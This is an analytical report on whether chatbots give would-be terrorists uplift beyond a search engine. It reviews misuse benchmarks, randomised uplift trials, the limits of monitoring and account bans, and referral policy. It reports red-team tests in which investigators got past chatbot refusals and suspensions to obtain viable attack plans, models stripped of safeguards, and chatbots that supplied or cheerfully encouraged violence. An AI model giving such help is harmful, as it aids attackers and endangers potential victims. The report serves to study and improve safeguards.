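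Researchers also need data on plots in which nobody used AI, so they can compare them with the AI cases. A police force could take all its terrorism cases over several years, record whether each suspect used a chatbot, and compare how far the plots got, allowing for the suspect's experience, accomplices and choice of weapon. More determined people may be more likely to consult a chatbot, so a difference in outcomes would not prove that the chatbot caused it. If examiners also searched every seized computer for private models, the study would show how much of the apparent preference for hosted services is real.

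*Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) proposes a permanent channel, similar to the centre Juelich wants, through which AI companies, online platforms and governments would report terrorist misuse of AI, check the reports and share the results. The channel could bring together records that are now scattered. It would answer the question about causes only if its members also reported the outcome of each plot and included cases without AI, which a system designed to detect misuse might never collect. Members would not need to publish the conversations, which could teach other people what to ask. An independent panel with access to the conversations could publish its judgement of whether the chatbot's help was decisive, useful or irrelevant in each case.

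## Whether AI adds to what a search engine gives

After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given the attacker information already available online. Sceptics say much the same about most warnings that chatbots could help attackers. Weapons manuals were on the internet long before chatbots, and a determined person could find them with a search engine. If so, chatbots give attackers very little extra help, and nobody is safer when they refuse to answer.

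Few people dispute that most of the information is online, but those who think AI adds something usually argue that finding it is only part of the work. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, compares would-be attackers to "vibe coders", people who can barely program but now make apps by describing what they want to an AI. The comparison slightly overstates how much chatbots help, because an AI can write the app itself, while someone with a chatbot's advice about a weapon still has to make the weapon.

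Still, a chatbot does several things that a search engine doesn't. A search on a dangerous subject returns accurate pages along with outdated, mistaken and invented ones, and a beginner may not be able to tell them apart. A chatbot selects information for them, combines it from several sources and fits it to their situation. If something goes wrong, they can describe the problem and ask again. The chatbot can also encourage them, which Hadley thinks matters a great deal for someone radicalising alone.

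Most of this helps only if the chatbot does it well. Beginners who can't judge ten web pages can't judge a chatbot's confident answer either, and by reading the pages they would at least have seen that the sources disagree.

Saving time also counts as uplift, and investigators from the Government Accountability Office found that chatbots produced attack plans in hours rather than weeks. How much this matters depends on what the person would have done without a chatbot. An impatient plotter might have lost interest, while a patient one would have spent weeks planning, which would have given the police longer to notice him.

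Researchers have tried two ways of measuring what AI adds. Some ask models harmful questions and grade the answers. Others give volunteers a task and compare those who have AI with those who have only a search engine.

### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which it calls the first test built specifically for terrorist misuse of AI. It listed 152 ways of misusing AI for terrorism (151 in its press release) and tested 26 of them on 27 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Four were hosted and 23 were open-weight, including two stripped of their safeguards.

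Each test was one question in English and one answer, with no follow-up and no retry after a refusal. The questions came in three versions, which stated a harmful purpose, a legitimate purpose or no particular purpose. Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses.

Graders judged uplift by how much the model's response added to what a search engine would have provided. For each question, software ran equivalent web searches and compiled what a competent person could have found in a similar time. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the graders also had to consider whether the response was accurate.

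About a third of the responses gave usable uplift, meaning they would have helped someone make a weapon or plan to kill many people in a way that a web search would not. Full refusals made up 57 per cent. Another 15 per cent were "hedged compliance", in which the model began by refusing and then supplied the content anyway. Someone who read only the first sentence of those responses would have scored them as safe.

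Models complied with 17 per cent of requests that stated an openly harmful purpose, and with 42 per cent when the same technical requests came with a legitimate one. This is a hard problem for developers because a model can't check why somebody is asking, but a model that ignored stated reasons would refuse many researchers, doctors and police officers who have honest reasons to ask about dangerous subjects.

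Refusals also varied by subject. Models refused about 80 per cent of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about some other weapons, including knives. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about secrecy and automated planning. The low refusal rate for knives is probably less worrying than it looks, since the boys in Pirkkala and Tira needed little technical advice to use one. Help with secrecy could matter more, because it might keep any kind of plot going for longer.

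The two models stripped of safeguards complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Among the others, hosted models were not consistently safer than open-weight ones. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, followed by a model from the Chinese company MiniMax.

On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one response that went beyond what was publicly available online. The graders considered responses from nine models accurate and specific enough to act on. These figures are based on each model's worst response, so they don't show how often a user would get such a response.

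The two models stripped of safeguards also raise the average. If every model gave the same number of responses, these two supplied about 185 of the 2,500, and about 175 of those complied. If all 175 gave usable uplift, excluding the two models would lower the share of responses with uplift from about 33 per cent to 28 per cent. The lower figure is still high, but it is more relevant to someone using an ordinary chatbot.

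### Why a compliance rate is not an uplift rate

A compliance rate measures how often a model gives the help asked for, while an uplift rate measures how often that help improves on what the person could have found anyway. The two differed in the pilot, where 57 per cent of responses were full refusals and only about 33 per cent gave usable uplift. The remaining one in ten or so did not refuse outright but added nothing useful to what a search would have found.

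"Compliance" can also be defined in different ways. If the testers used the three versions of each question equally often, and the version with no stated purpose had a compliance rate between 17 and 42 per cent, the overall rate would be between 25 and 34 per cent. That is well below the 43 per cent of responses that were not full refusals, so the figures of 17 and 42 per cent probably leave out hedged or partial answers. A test that counted those answers as compliance would produce higher rates for the same models.

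A model can have a higher compliance rate than another but a lower uplift rate. If testers asked two models 100 harmful questions each, the first might answer 80, with 70 of those answers repeating what is on the first page of search results. Its compliance rate would be 80 per cent and its uplift rate 10 per cent. The second might answer only 30, but 25 of those answers might solve a problem that a search would not have solved, giving it rates of 30 and 25 per cent. A developer who looked only at compliance would worry more about the first model, although the second adds more to what a search gives.

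Wrong answers also make uplift harder to measure. A model that presents an invented procedure as fact has complied with the request, but its answer may set the user back by weeks or injure him. A scale that starts at "no help" cannot record this negative uplift.

Neither rate accounts for how much each answer matters. A hundred answers about choosing a cheap phone might help a plotter less than one that explains why his device keeps failing. Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges this, saying that the severity of the help matters more than how often a model refuses.

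### The October run

By October 2026 the organisation had tested more than 130 models, and three in five had failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), the researchers sent the models hundreds of requests, some of which openly stated a terrorist purpose.

The July figure of a third was a share of responses and the October figure of 60 per cent is a share of models, so the increase does not in itself show a sharp deterioration. A model now fails if it gives "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject", or if it scores below 90 out of 100 overall.

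The first half of that rule is very strict, and it gets stricter as testers ask more questions. If a model gives such an answer with probability p each time, and its answers are independent, its chance of failing after n questions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Under the strict rule, a single unsafe answer fails the model. A model that gives an unsafe answer to one in every hundred questions would have an 18 per cent chance of failing a 20-question test and a 95 per cent chance of failing a 300-question test, though it would be equally safe in both. There is a good argument for the rule, since a plotter can also keep asking and may need only one answer. But the result is a poor guide to how likely he is to get that answer on any particular day.

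The overall failure rate also depends on which models are tested. *The Express Tribune's* summary, *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026), says that every model stripped of its safeguards failed. If 30 of the 130 models had been stripped, for example, they would account for 30 of the 78 failures, and 48 of the other 100 models would have failed. Testers could therefore raise the overall rate by adding more stripped models, which are easy to find. The researchers counted more than 29,000 Hugging Face repositories advertising uncensored or unprotected models.

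One of Meta's small open-weight models provides a more useful comparison, because the researchers tested it before and after somebody removed its safeguards. Its score fell from 97 to about 3. The original refused requests about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation, and the altered version answered them in detail. This is strong evidence that the model became more willing to answer, but not that it gave attackers similarly more help than a search engine would.

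The researchers found no sign of terrorist or extremist groups using the models they tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. Meta said its models go through safety evaluations and that its policies forbid harmful use. Hugging Face said it regularly moderates content that breaks its rules, and warned that some of the report's recommendations could undermine open research.

### How far to trust the grades

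Tech Against Terrorism wrote the questions, graded the responses and announced the results. In describing the pilot, Hadley does not say whether people or software assigned the grades, or how often two graders agreed. Agreement matters because "usable" is a judgement, and one grader might give credit for a well-organised list of obvious steps that another thinks anyone could have written.

The pilot's comparison with web searches is a strength, since most tests of harmful requests leave it out, but its value depends on the quality of the searches. If the software missed a manual that a committed extremist would have found, the pilot would credit the model with information that was easy to obtain. An extremist may also have sources that a search engine does not reach, such as a private chat room where people share manuals. For him, the pilot would exaggerate what AI adds. It could understate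 what AI adds for a teenager who searches badly and gives up quickly.

The graders assessed accuracy for the most dangerous weapons by reading the text, since nobody could responsibly test it by building them. Experts can often spot an impossible step this way, but they are less likely to notice one that works in principle and would fail when a beginner tried it at home. A high grade therefore means that the text looked useful to the graders, but it doesn't show that someone could build a working weapon from it.

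Tech Against Terrorism also advocates changes to safety testing. It wants developers to treat terrorism as a separate category, recommends independent benchmarks, and has offered to help companies build its list of misuses into their tests. These ideas would be harder to promote if its benchmark had found nothing. But it paid for the pilot itself and published the finding that some open-weight models did as well at refusing as the best hosted ones, which doesn't fit well with Hadley's emphasis on open-weight models. The organisation's interest is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test, but it doesn't justify ignoring the results.

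Hadley calls the pilot's figures lower bounds, because the testers asked each question only once and did not press a model that refused. That is reasonable for disposition, since persistent users will get more answers than those who ask once and accept a refusal. It is less convincing for uplift, because longer conversations can also produce more mistakes, and the 126 kinds of misuse that the pilot left out might leave less room for AI to help than the 26 it tested.

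The pilot also cannot test Hadley's argument about encouragement over months of conversation, because each test was over after one reply.

### Trials with written tasks

Randomised controlled trials give better evidence of whether AI adds to what a search engine gives. Researchers give volunteers the same task and randomly choose who may use AI and who gets only a search engine. The two groups should then be alike in other respects, so a large difference in their results is probably due to AI. Most of the relevant trials are about biology, which worries governments and AI companies more than guns or knives do.

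RAND ran an early test of whether AI adds to what a search engine gives, using models available in the summer of 2023. It assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with an AI model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Experts found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Fifteen teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the models are now very old.

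*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. The participants were not experts, though most were required to have taken at least one relevant college course. Each played an attacker with an invented life history and motive, and planned a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

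The trial tested two kinds of help separately. One group planned from scratch with AI, and the researchers compared their plans with those of people who had only a search engine. Another group made a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second. The distinction is sensible because somebody stuck on a bad plan may need different help from somebody with no plan.

Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, not for the other three kinds. In several cases, the AI-assisted plans were rated as highly as an expert's instructions but were not confirmed to be better than the search group's plans, so an answer can look expert even when AI gives the user no advantage over a search engine.

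The revision result is harder to interpret because nobody in the trial revised a plan on the second day without AI. Any improvement in the plans could have come partly from a night's sleep and another day's work.

AI made a much clearer difference in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI companies, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The researchers gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer exercises, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets of tasks. They also beat experts using the internet on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert results.

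Zhang and colleagues report that AI made the novices 4.16 times more accurate, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds, not of correct answers. The share of correct answers rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. This is a large gain, but novices with AI still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong.

The one exception was a set of tasks for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. The group without AI scored 58 per cent and the group with AI 53 per cent, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI had less to add because participants no longer had to search for the paper. If they are right, a good part of AI's help lies in getting a novice to the right source. But this set is a weak test of the idea, because the researchers accidentally left out part of its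 instructions and the AI sometimes refused to help.

AI may also help people correct their mistakes. Software that analysed the participants' written answers found more corrections of major errors among people who had AI, although the estimate is very uncertain. Few participants said that spotting errors was the most useful thing AI did. More chose explaining concepts or helping to find information.

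AI also made participants more confident, when they were already too confident. Participants with AI who said they were completely sure of an answer were right about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those without AI. Misplaced confidence would have worse consequences for someone working with explosives than for someone taking a written test.

The study has other weaknesses. Ten participants switched between the groups with and without AI, while the other 47 stayed in one group, and everyone knew whether they had AI. Nearly 90 per cent of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, but some may have run into them without reporting it.

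### Trials in a laboratory

Answering a question about a procedure is easier than carrying it out. In an early pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, researchers tried to measure practical skill in employees who had never done this kind of laboratory work, but they tested only ten people, far too few for a reliable estimate.

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, then ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, and gave 77 of them AI and the internet and the other 76 the internet alone. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers blocked AI summaries in the second group's search results, so that group searched without AI.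 The AI models used in the trial did not have the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a plausible range of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters, making no difference, or more than doubling it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support, as with this result.

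The trial was less informative than its size suggests because so few people succeeded. Before it began, the researchers assumed that about 19 per cent would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some results suggested a smaller benefit. On the core task that people completed most often, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. At almost every intermediate step the researchers tracked, more of the AI group succeeded. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main result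 was known, so it deserves less weight.

The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became surer that it would have helped. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that needed the most precise technical choices. People who used AI more did no better on the task the researchers checked, though 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the AI to examine.

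Two funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI companies), each had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance and kept the people judging the results from knowing who had used AI, which leaves little room for anyone to bias the results.

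This trial and Zhang's could both be right, because they measured different things. A novice with AI can give a much better answer on paper and still contaminate a sample or misread an instrument. Sceptics predicted roughly this when they argued that written information is only part of a skill. The laboratory trial supports them, but the ranges around its estimates are too wide to prove that the practical gain is small.

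### What the trials say about extremists

None of these volunteers wanted to hurt anyone. They were paid, had a safe place to work and had no reason to hide. Those in the laboratory trial also had the equipment and could take materials from a stock list, which removed several obstacles that would stop an attacker. An attacker might be more persistent than a student paid by the hour, or he might be frightened, isolated and a worse judge of what he reads, so it is difficult to say how the results would differ for real attackers.

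Biology is also a poor stand-in for most terrorism, because the attackers in the documented cases used knives, vehicles, guns and explosives. AI can't make much difference to a task that nearly everyone can do, such as a stabbing, or to one that nearly everyone fails even with its help. It should help most with tasks of middling difficulty, where a fair number of people get stuck but a hint would get some of them through. Building an explosive device may be such a task, but no comparable public trial has tested this.

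Boko Haram resembles the lone novices in the trials even less. Its units included bomb-makers and engineers, and they had years to learn how to use the chatbots, so the trial results hardly apply to them.

The trials have still changed some experts' minds. The laboratory result surprised most of those who had tried to predict it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a future repeat with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expect much of any laboratory gain not to carry over to the real world. The same should be true of terrorism, for the practical reasons sceptics give.

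### A trial that would settle the question

A better trial would use a harmless physical task with stages similar to those of preparing an attack. Participants would have to find out how to make an unfamiliar device, buy the parts within a budget, assemble it and work out why it failed the first time. An independent judge who did not know which tools they had used would check whether it worked. The device should have no connection with weapons, so that the trial could not teach anyone dangerous skills or produce dangerous instructions.

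The researchers would randomly assign people to four groups. The first would use a search engine without AI, and the second would use today's search engine, with AI summaries. The third would use one of the best hosted chatbots. The fourth would use a model with its safeguards removed, small enough to run at home, which would show how much capability an attacker loses by choosing privacy. All four groups should practise with their tools beforehand, since a person who has never used a chatbot for a hard problem will underestimate what it can do.

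The number of people needed for the trial would depend on the difficulty of the task. With the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, detecting a rise in success from 5 to 10 per cent takes about 435 people in each group, while detecting a rise from 20 to 40 per cent takes only about 80. The researchers should therefore run a small pilot to find a task that about a fifth of people can manage with a search engine. Four groups of 80 would make 320 people, about twice as many as in the Active Site trial. The researchers could then repeat the trial with experienced makers, to see whether AI adds as much for people like Boko Haram's technicians.

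Researchers should also record how long each person took, which mistakes came from the AI and who gave up. People who kept going only because a chatbot encouraged them would be especially interesting, although enthusiasm for building a harmless device is a poor proxy for willingness to kill.

Because the task is harmless, safeguards would rarely affect the results. The trial would measure how much a model helps when it answers, and a benchmark like Tech Against Terrorism's could measure how often it answers harmful requests. If AI raised the success rate by 20 percentage points but a hosted chatbot answered only a quarter of the equivalent harmful requests, a plotter who asked once and then went back to his search engine would gain about 5 points. With a weaker model stripped of its safeguards that answered everything, he would get the full gain measured for that model in the trial. A plotter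 who kept asking the hosted chatbot would gain more than 5 points.

One of the Active Site trial's co-authors, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), said the trial cost $1.9 million and that skilled staff were harder to find than money. Four people worked on it for more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. He proposes new trials about every six months, with several models in each, and wants researchers to publish their predictions beforehand.

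This schedule would suit hosted models, because a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial reveals a problem a few months after release. But people would already have downloaded an open-weight model by then, so a trial could affect the decision to publish its weights only if it finished before release.

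## How far hosted services can keep violent users out

A company that hosts a model can filter its answers, review conversations, check who its users are, close accounts, call the police, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Each measure misses some people, so companies use several together. In spring 2026, American government investigators still got attack plans from the four most used chatbots. In a separate study, most of the ten popular chatbots tested helped users who had barely tried to hide an interest in violence.

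### What each layer can catch

Trained refusal works best against people who reveal what they want. A model can consider the whole conversation, so it may refuse an ordinary request from someone who has just talked about revenge. It has much less evidence of a plotter's purpose when he doesn't mention it.

OpenAI's newer training method, which rewards safe partial answers as well as refusals, may have weakened this layer on some subjects. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, asked an older and a newer OpenAI model about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs. In a presentation for CCDH, Kaun (2026) reported harmful content in 53 per cent of the newer model's responses and 43 per cent of the older one's. None of the questions concerned attacks on other people, so the results are only weak evidence of how the method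 works against violent users.

Filters can block a dangerous answer, but a filter that looks for dangerous content will probably let through a request for a street map, whatever the user said earlier. Filters can also act too late. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes a conversation on Character.AI, a service where people chat with fictional characters. A notice about the content filter appeared only after the character had encouraged violence against a company's chief executive.

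Companies also look for signs of misuse that build up over days or weeks. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes finding them through the company's own detection systems and reports from users. User reports help on a social network, where other people can see a threat, but a private chatbot conversation has no other user to report the person planning an attack.

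Automated detection is easiest when a company can search for known material. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic made 14,825 reports about child sexual abuse, and 85 per cent of them came from comparing files with digital fingerprints of known images. Nobody could compile a similar library of attack plans, because plotters word their questions differently. Novelists, historians and police officers also use many of the same words.

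Attack planning is also very rare, so even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning attacks, and its software flags 90 of them and one in 10,000 of the other users. The software will flag about 10,000 innocent people, and fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged users will be planning an attack.

Human reviewers can improve on this. If they dismiss 99 per cent of the innocent users and keep 80 of the plotters, about 180 people will remain under suspicion, 44 per cent of them plotters and the other 100 or so innocent. The company would have read 10,000 innocent people's conversations to get this result, and would still have missed 20 plotters.

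A company can close the account of anyone it decides is dangerous. Anthropic did so in every case in its September 2026 report on misuse, according to The Next Web. But a company usually has to see some misuse first. Anthropic knew that the weapons cell in Yemen had test-fired a rocket, which suggests that the work was well advanced when Anthropic closed the accounts. AP (2026) reported that the cell had not managed to field a working weapon.

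Anthropic also found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Stronger safeguards may have kept violent users out, but those models may also have been available for less of the period, or Anthropic may have missed some cases.

Identity checks could make it harder for a banned user to come back, and age checks could keep out some of the teenagers who now appear in many terrorism cases. But neither can show what someone plans to do. The soldier in Las Vegas would presumably have passed any check a chatbot company was likely to use. An organisation can also ask someone with a clean record to open accounts for it, much as Boko Haram relied on contacts abroad. Checks would also burden people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents and victims of abuse.

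A report to the police can prevent an attack, not just end a conversation. But the company has to know who the user is and be confident enough in its suspicion to act.

### The Government Accountability Office's tests

The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in November, reports the results of covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, requested the work. Investigators randomly assigned two of the platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid.

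All four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got past these safeguards every time and obtained a plan from each platform in under 12 hours. GAO warned that the time could vary with the subject and the user's experience.

GAO judged all four plans viable. Its staff researched them, visited locations and interviewed experts, including a bomb squad commander. The experts also advised on which parts staff could check safely. This is a more demanding check than reading an answer and deciding whether it looks dangerous, but much less demanding than carrying out a plan.

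The plans also had mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place, and that investigators noticed an obstacle that would have made another harder to carry out. An attacker who visited the location might find such errors quickly, but the visit would put him at some risk.

According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO tested each platform once and did not reveal which one had produced which plan, so the results cannot be used to rank the companies. They are also compatible with a fairly wide range of failure rates. If such investigators succeeded only 60 per cent of the time, they would still succeed in all four tests about 13 per cent of the time.

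GAO acknowledges in the summary of *Artificial Intelligence* that the information was not new, so the uplift it describes is the time saved. That saving is plausible, but its size remains a matter of judgement because the tests were designed to find out what the platforms would produce, not how long the same investigators would have needed with a search engine.

The companies mostly replied that they were improving their products. Anthropic said it took the finding seriously and did not dispute that a determined tester could obtain harmful content, but it could not verify GAO's results. Google said GAO had tested earlier models, which is a fair point but would apply to almost any test that took months to publish. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it was working to make each release safer.

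Outsiders cannot easily judge these replies because GAO removed specific results from the public version to prevent misuse. It offered to share its findings with the companies on request. Repeating the tests on the newer models would show whether the improvements stop the investigators or only slow them down.

GAO's report offered observations but no formal recommendations. It concluded that the technology "can potentially be dangerous" in its current state and that misuse is a growing risk. In an earlier briefing, GAO said that developers' incentives mostly reward performance rather than security. If that is right, companies may underinvest in safeguards even when they know how to improve them.

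### The tests of ten chatbots

CCDH and CNN simulated a much less determined user. In November and December 2025, their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and talked to ten chatbots about violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings.

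Each conversation began with two messages that suggested an interest in violence, followed by two requests for practical help. The researchers ran every scenario twice, which gave them 72 responses to grade from each chatbot and 720 altogether.

On average, the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75 per cent of the time. Perplexity did so in every response and Meta AI in 97 per cent. Claude refused in 49 of its 72 responses, or 68 per cent, and Snapchat's My AI also refused in more than half. With only 72 responses each, a difference of a few points between two chatbots would mean little, but the gap between the best and worst is far too wide to be due to chance.

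Few of the chatbots tried to talk the user out of violence. Claude did so in 76 per cent of its responses and the other nine in about 5 per cent on average, for an overall average of 12 per cent. Claude discouraged the user more often than it refused, so it must sometimes have given a warning without refusing.

Character.AI, by contrast, actively encouraged violence seven times. DeepSeek ended its advice on choosing a weapon with a cheerful farewell that AFP quoted in its headline, *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. Such replies may give users nothing they couldn't find elsewhere, but they are the kind of encouragement that worries Hunter.

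Gizmodo notes that My AI is built on ChatGPT, which helped in more than half of its responses. Snapchat's own instructions and filters may explain why My AI helped less often. If so, a company can make a model considerably safer without retraining it. But Snapchat may also have been using a different version of ChatGPT.

Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, told AFP that the risk was entirely preventable and cited Claude as proof. The comparison shows that most of the companies could have done better. But "entirely preventable" is an overstatement, because Claude failed to refuse almost a third of the time, and GAO's investigators later got a viable plan from it as well.

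The study also cannot show how often a more cautious chatbot would turn away people it should help. All of the scenarios involved someone planning violence, so a chatbot that refused every question would have got a perfect score for refusals. To measure mistaken refusals, the researchers would need to run similar conversations with harmless users, such as a bullied boy who is angry but not dangerous.

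Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes after the study, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models.

### Why the two sets of tests give different results

GAO measured whether determined investigators could ever get a complete plan, while CCDH and CNN measured how often a chatbot's first response helped a careless user who had already revealed his violent intent. Claude could therefore do best in one test and still fail the other.

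If a chatbot refuses 68 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who asks five times has an 85 per cent chance of getting at least one response that is not a refusal. A good refusal rate puts off people who give up easily but does much less to stop people who keep trying. Monitoring and suspension can limit how many attempts persistent users get.

The tests also used different standards for what counts as help. GAO asked whether a whole plan would work. CCDH and CNN counted individual pieces of assistance, some of which, such as a map of a school campus, are easy to find with a search engine. A chatbot shouldn't give that map to someone who has just asked about school shooters, but having it barely improves their ability to carry out an attack.

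The CCDH results are probably the better guide for impulsive teenagers. Many of them never seriously try to get round a refusal, and a chatbot that detects what is happening might direct them to help. GAO's results are more relevant to an organisation with time, trained staff and a reason to persist.

### Users with several accounts

Suspensions are a weak defence against an organisation. Boko Haram's units kept accounts with several companies, so losing one did little to hinder them. Members could continue on another service, and because one company's ban gave the others no warning, their questions there might look like those of a new customer.

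Companies could reduce this problem by sharing what they know, or at least by telling one another about accounts they have closed for attack planning. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its 2026 cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Anthropic therefore decides what to share, and its competitors have no way of knowing what it held back.

Sharing weaker warning signs, as Juelich proposes, could achieve more. In the earlier example, a service's software flagged 90 of 100 plotters and one in 10,000 innocent people. Suppose the same people also used a second service with equally good software. If the two services made mistakes independently, both would flag 81 of the plotters and only about one innocent person.

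Sharing would still help, but by less than calculated, because the companies' mistakes would not be independent. A thriller writer who worries one company will worry another for the same reason, and their agreement might make an innocent explanation seem less likely than it is. Sharing would also not help catch plotters who used only one service.

It would also spread errors. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3 per cent. That is not the rate of false alarms about terrorism, because the figures cover every kind of violation, many people who deserve a ban appeal anyway, some people who were wrongly banned never appeal, and the company was judging its own decisions.

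But if other companies had automatically copied those bans, 1,700 people could have lost access to several services and had to appeal to each one. It would be safer to treat another company's warning as a reason to examine an account than as a reason to close it. The company that sent the warning should also have to tell the others when it reverses a ban.

### When a company should tell the police

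The February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada is the clearest case of a company knowing about a violent user before an attack. OpenAI staff had flagged the attacker's use of ChatGPT, according to CCDH's summary in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police.

OpenAI said that the account had not shown "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* adds that the attacker opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT before the attack. The ban therefore did not keep the attacker out, and OpenAI evidently failed to connect the two accounts in time.

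Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police might have found too little to act on in June, or they might have visited, offered help or looked for weapons. But a company that refers users only when an attack is imminent will not report most planning while there is still plenty of time to intervene. Banning such a user without telling anyone is also dangerous, because the company may lose track of someone the police don't know about.

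After the shooting, OpenAI wrote to the Canadian government that it would get better at detecting people who evade its safeguards and would prioritize the highest-risk users.

The family of a badly wounded child has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave the attacker "information, guidance, and assistance" and that the company knew about long-range planning for an attack and did nothing. To show that the chatbot's help mattered, the family would need evidence of what it contributed to the attack. The claim about OpenAI's inaction would depend instead on what its staff knew and what the police would probably have done with a warning.

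ABC News reports that authorities say a gunman in Florida also used AI to plan a mass shooting, and Florida has opened an inquiry into OpenAI. An attacker's use of a chatbot does not by itself show that the company noticed him, so investigators would need its internal records to learn whether software flagged the conversations, whether anyone read them and why nobody acted.

The boy who stabbed three classmates in Pirkkala had spent months refining his manifesto and plan with a chatbot, according to an analysis that Security Management cites. If so, OpenAI had months to detect a pattern. No public evidence shows that it flagged him, so the case looks more like a possible failure to detect him than a decision not to report him.

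A legal duty to warn would require companies to tell the police, or the person at risk, about a serious threat. If companies could be punished for staying silent but not for making a mistaken report, they would have good reason to report almost everything. In the earlier example, 100 innocent people remained under suspicion even after careful review, and the police could send armed officers to some of their homes. The police would also have less time for the 80 real plotters.

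Monitoring conversations also reduces users' privacy. Many people tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, including violent thoughts that they will never act on. If they expect a company to pass these thoughts on, some will stop talking about them, and others will move to a model on their own computer, where no company can notice a real plan. Stricter safeguards would also turn away some researchers, journalists and police officers who need to ask about attacks for their work.

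Police can already ask a company for a user's records, and Anthropic publishes figures on such requests. But officers have to know whom to ask about, so these requests are of little use when only the company has reason to suspect the user.

A better threshold would depend less on when an attack might happen and more on how specific and practical the planning has become. A user who has named a victim and is trying to get a weapon deserves a referral even if the attack is months away, while someone who makes a single hateful remark usually does not. Companies could publish the threshold, the number of referrals they make, and how often the police found a real threat. This would help the public judge whether companies report too much or too little.

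### Bills in Congress

The main American bill on terrorism and AI is the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, sponsored by August Pfluger, a Texas Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on counterterrorism. The House passed it in November 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe*, the bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess each year the threat from terrorist groups that use generative AI. It would not require AI companies to take any action.

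In March 2026 the bill was still in the Senate's homeland security committee and had not received a vote. If it does not pass both chambers before a new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

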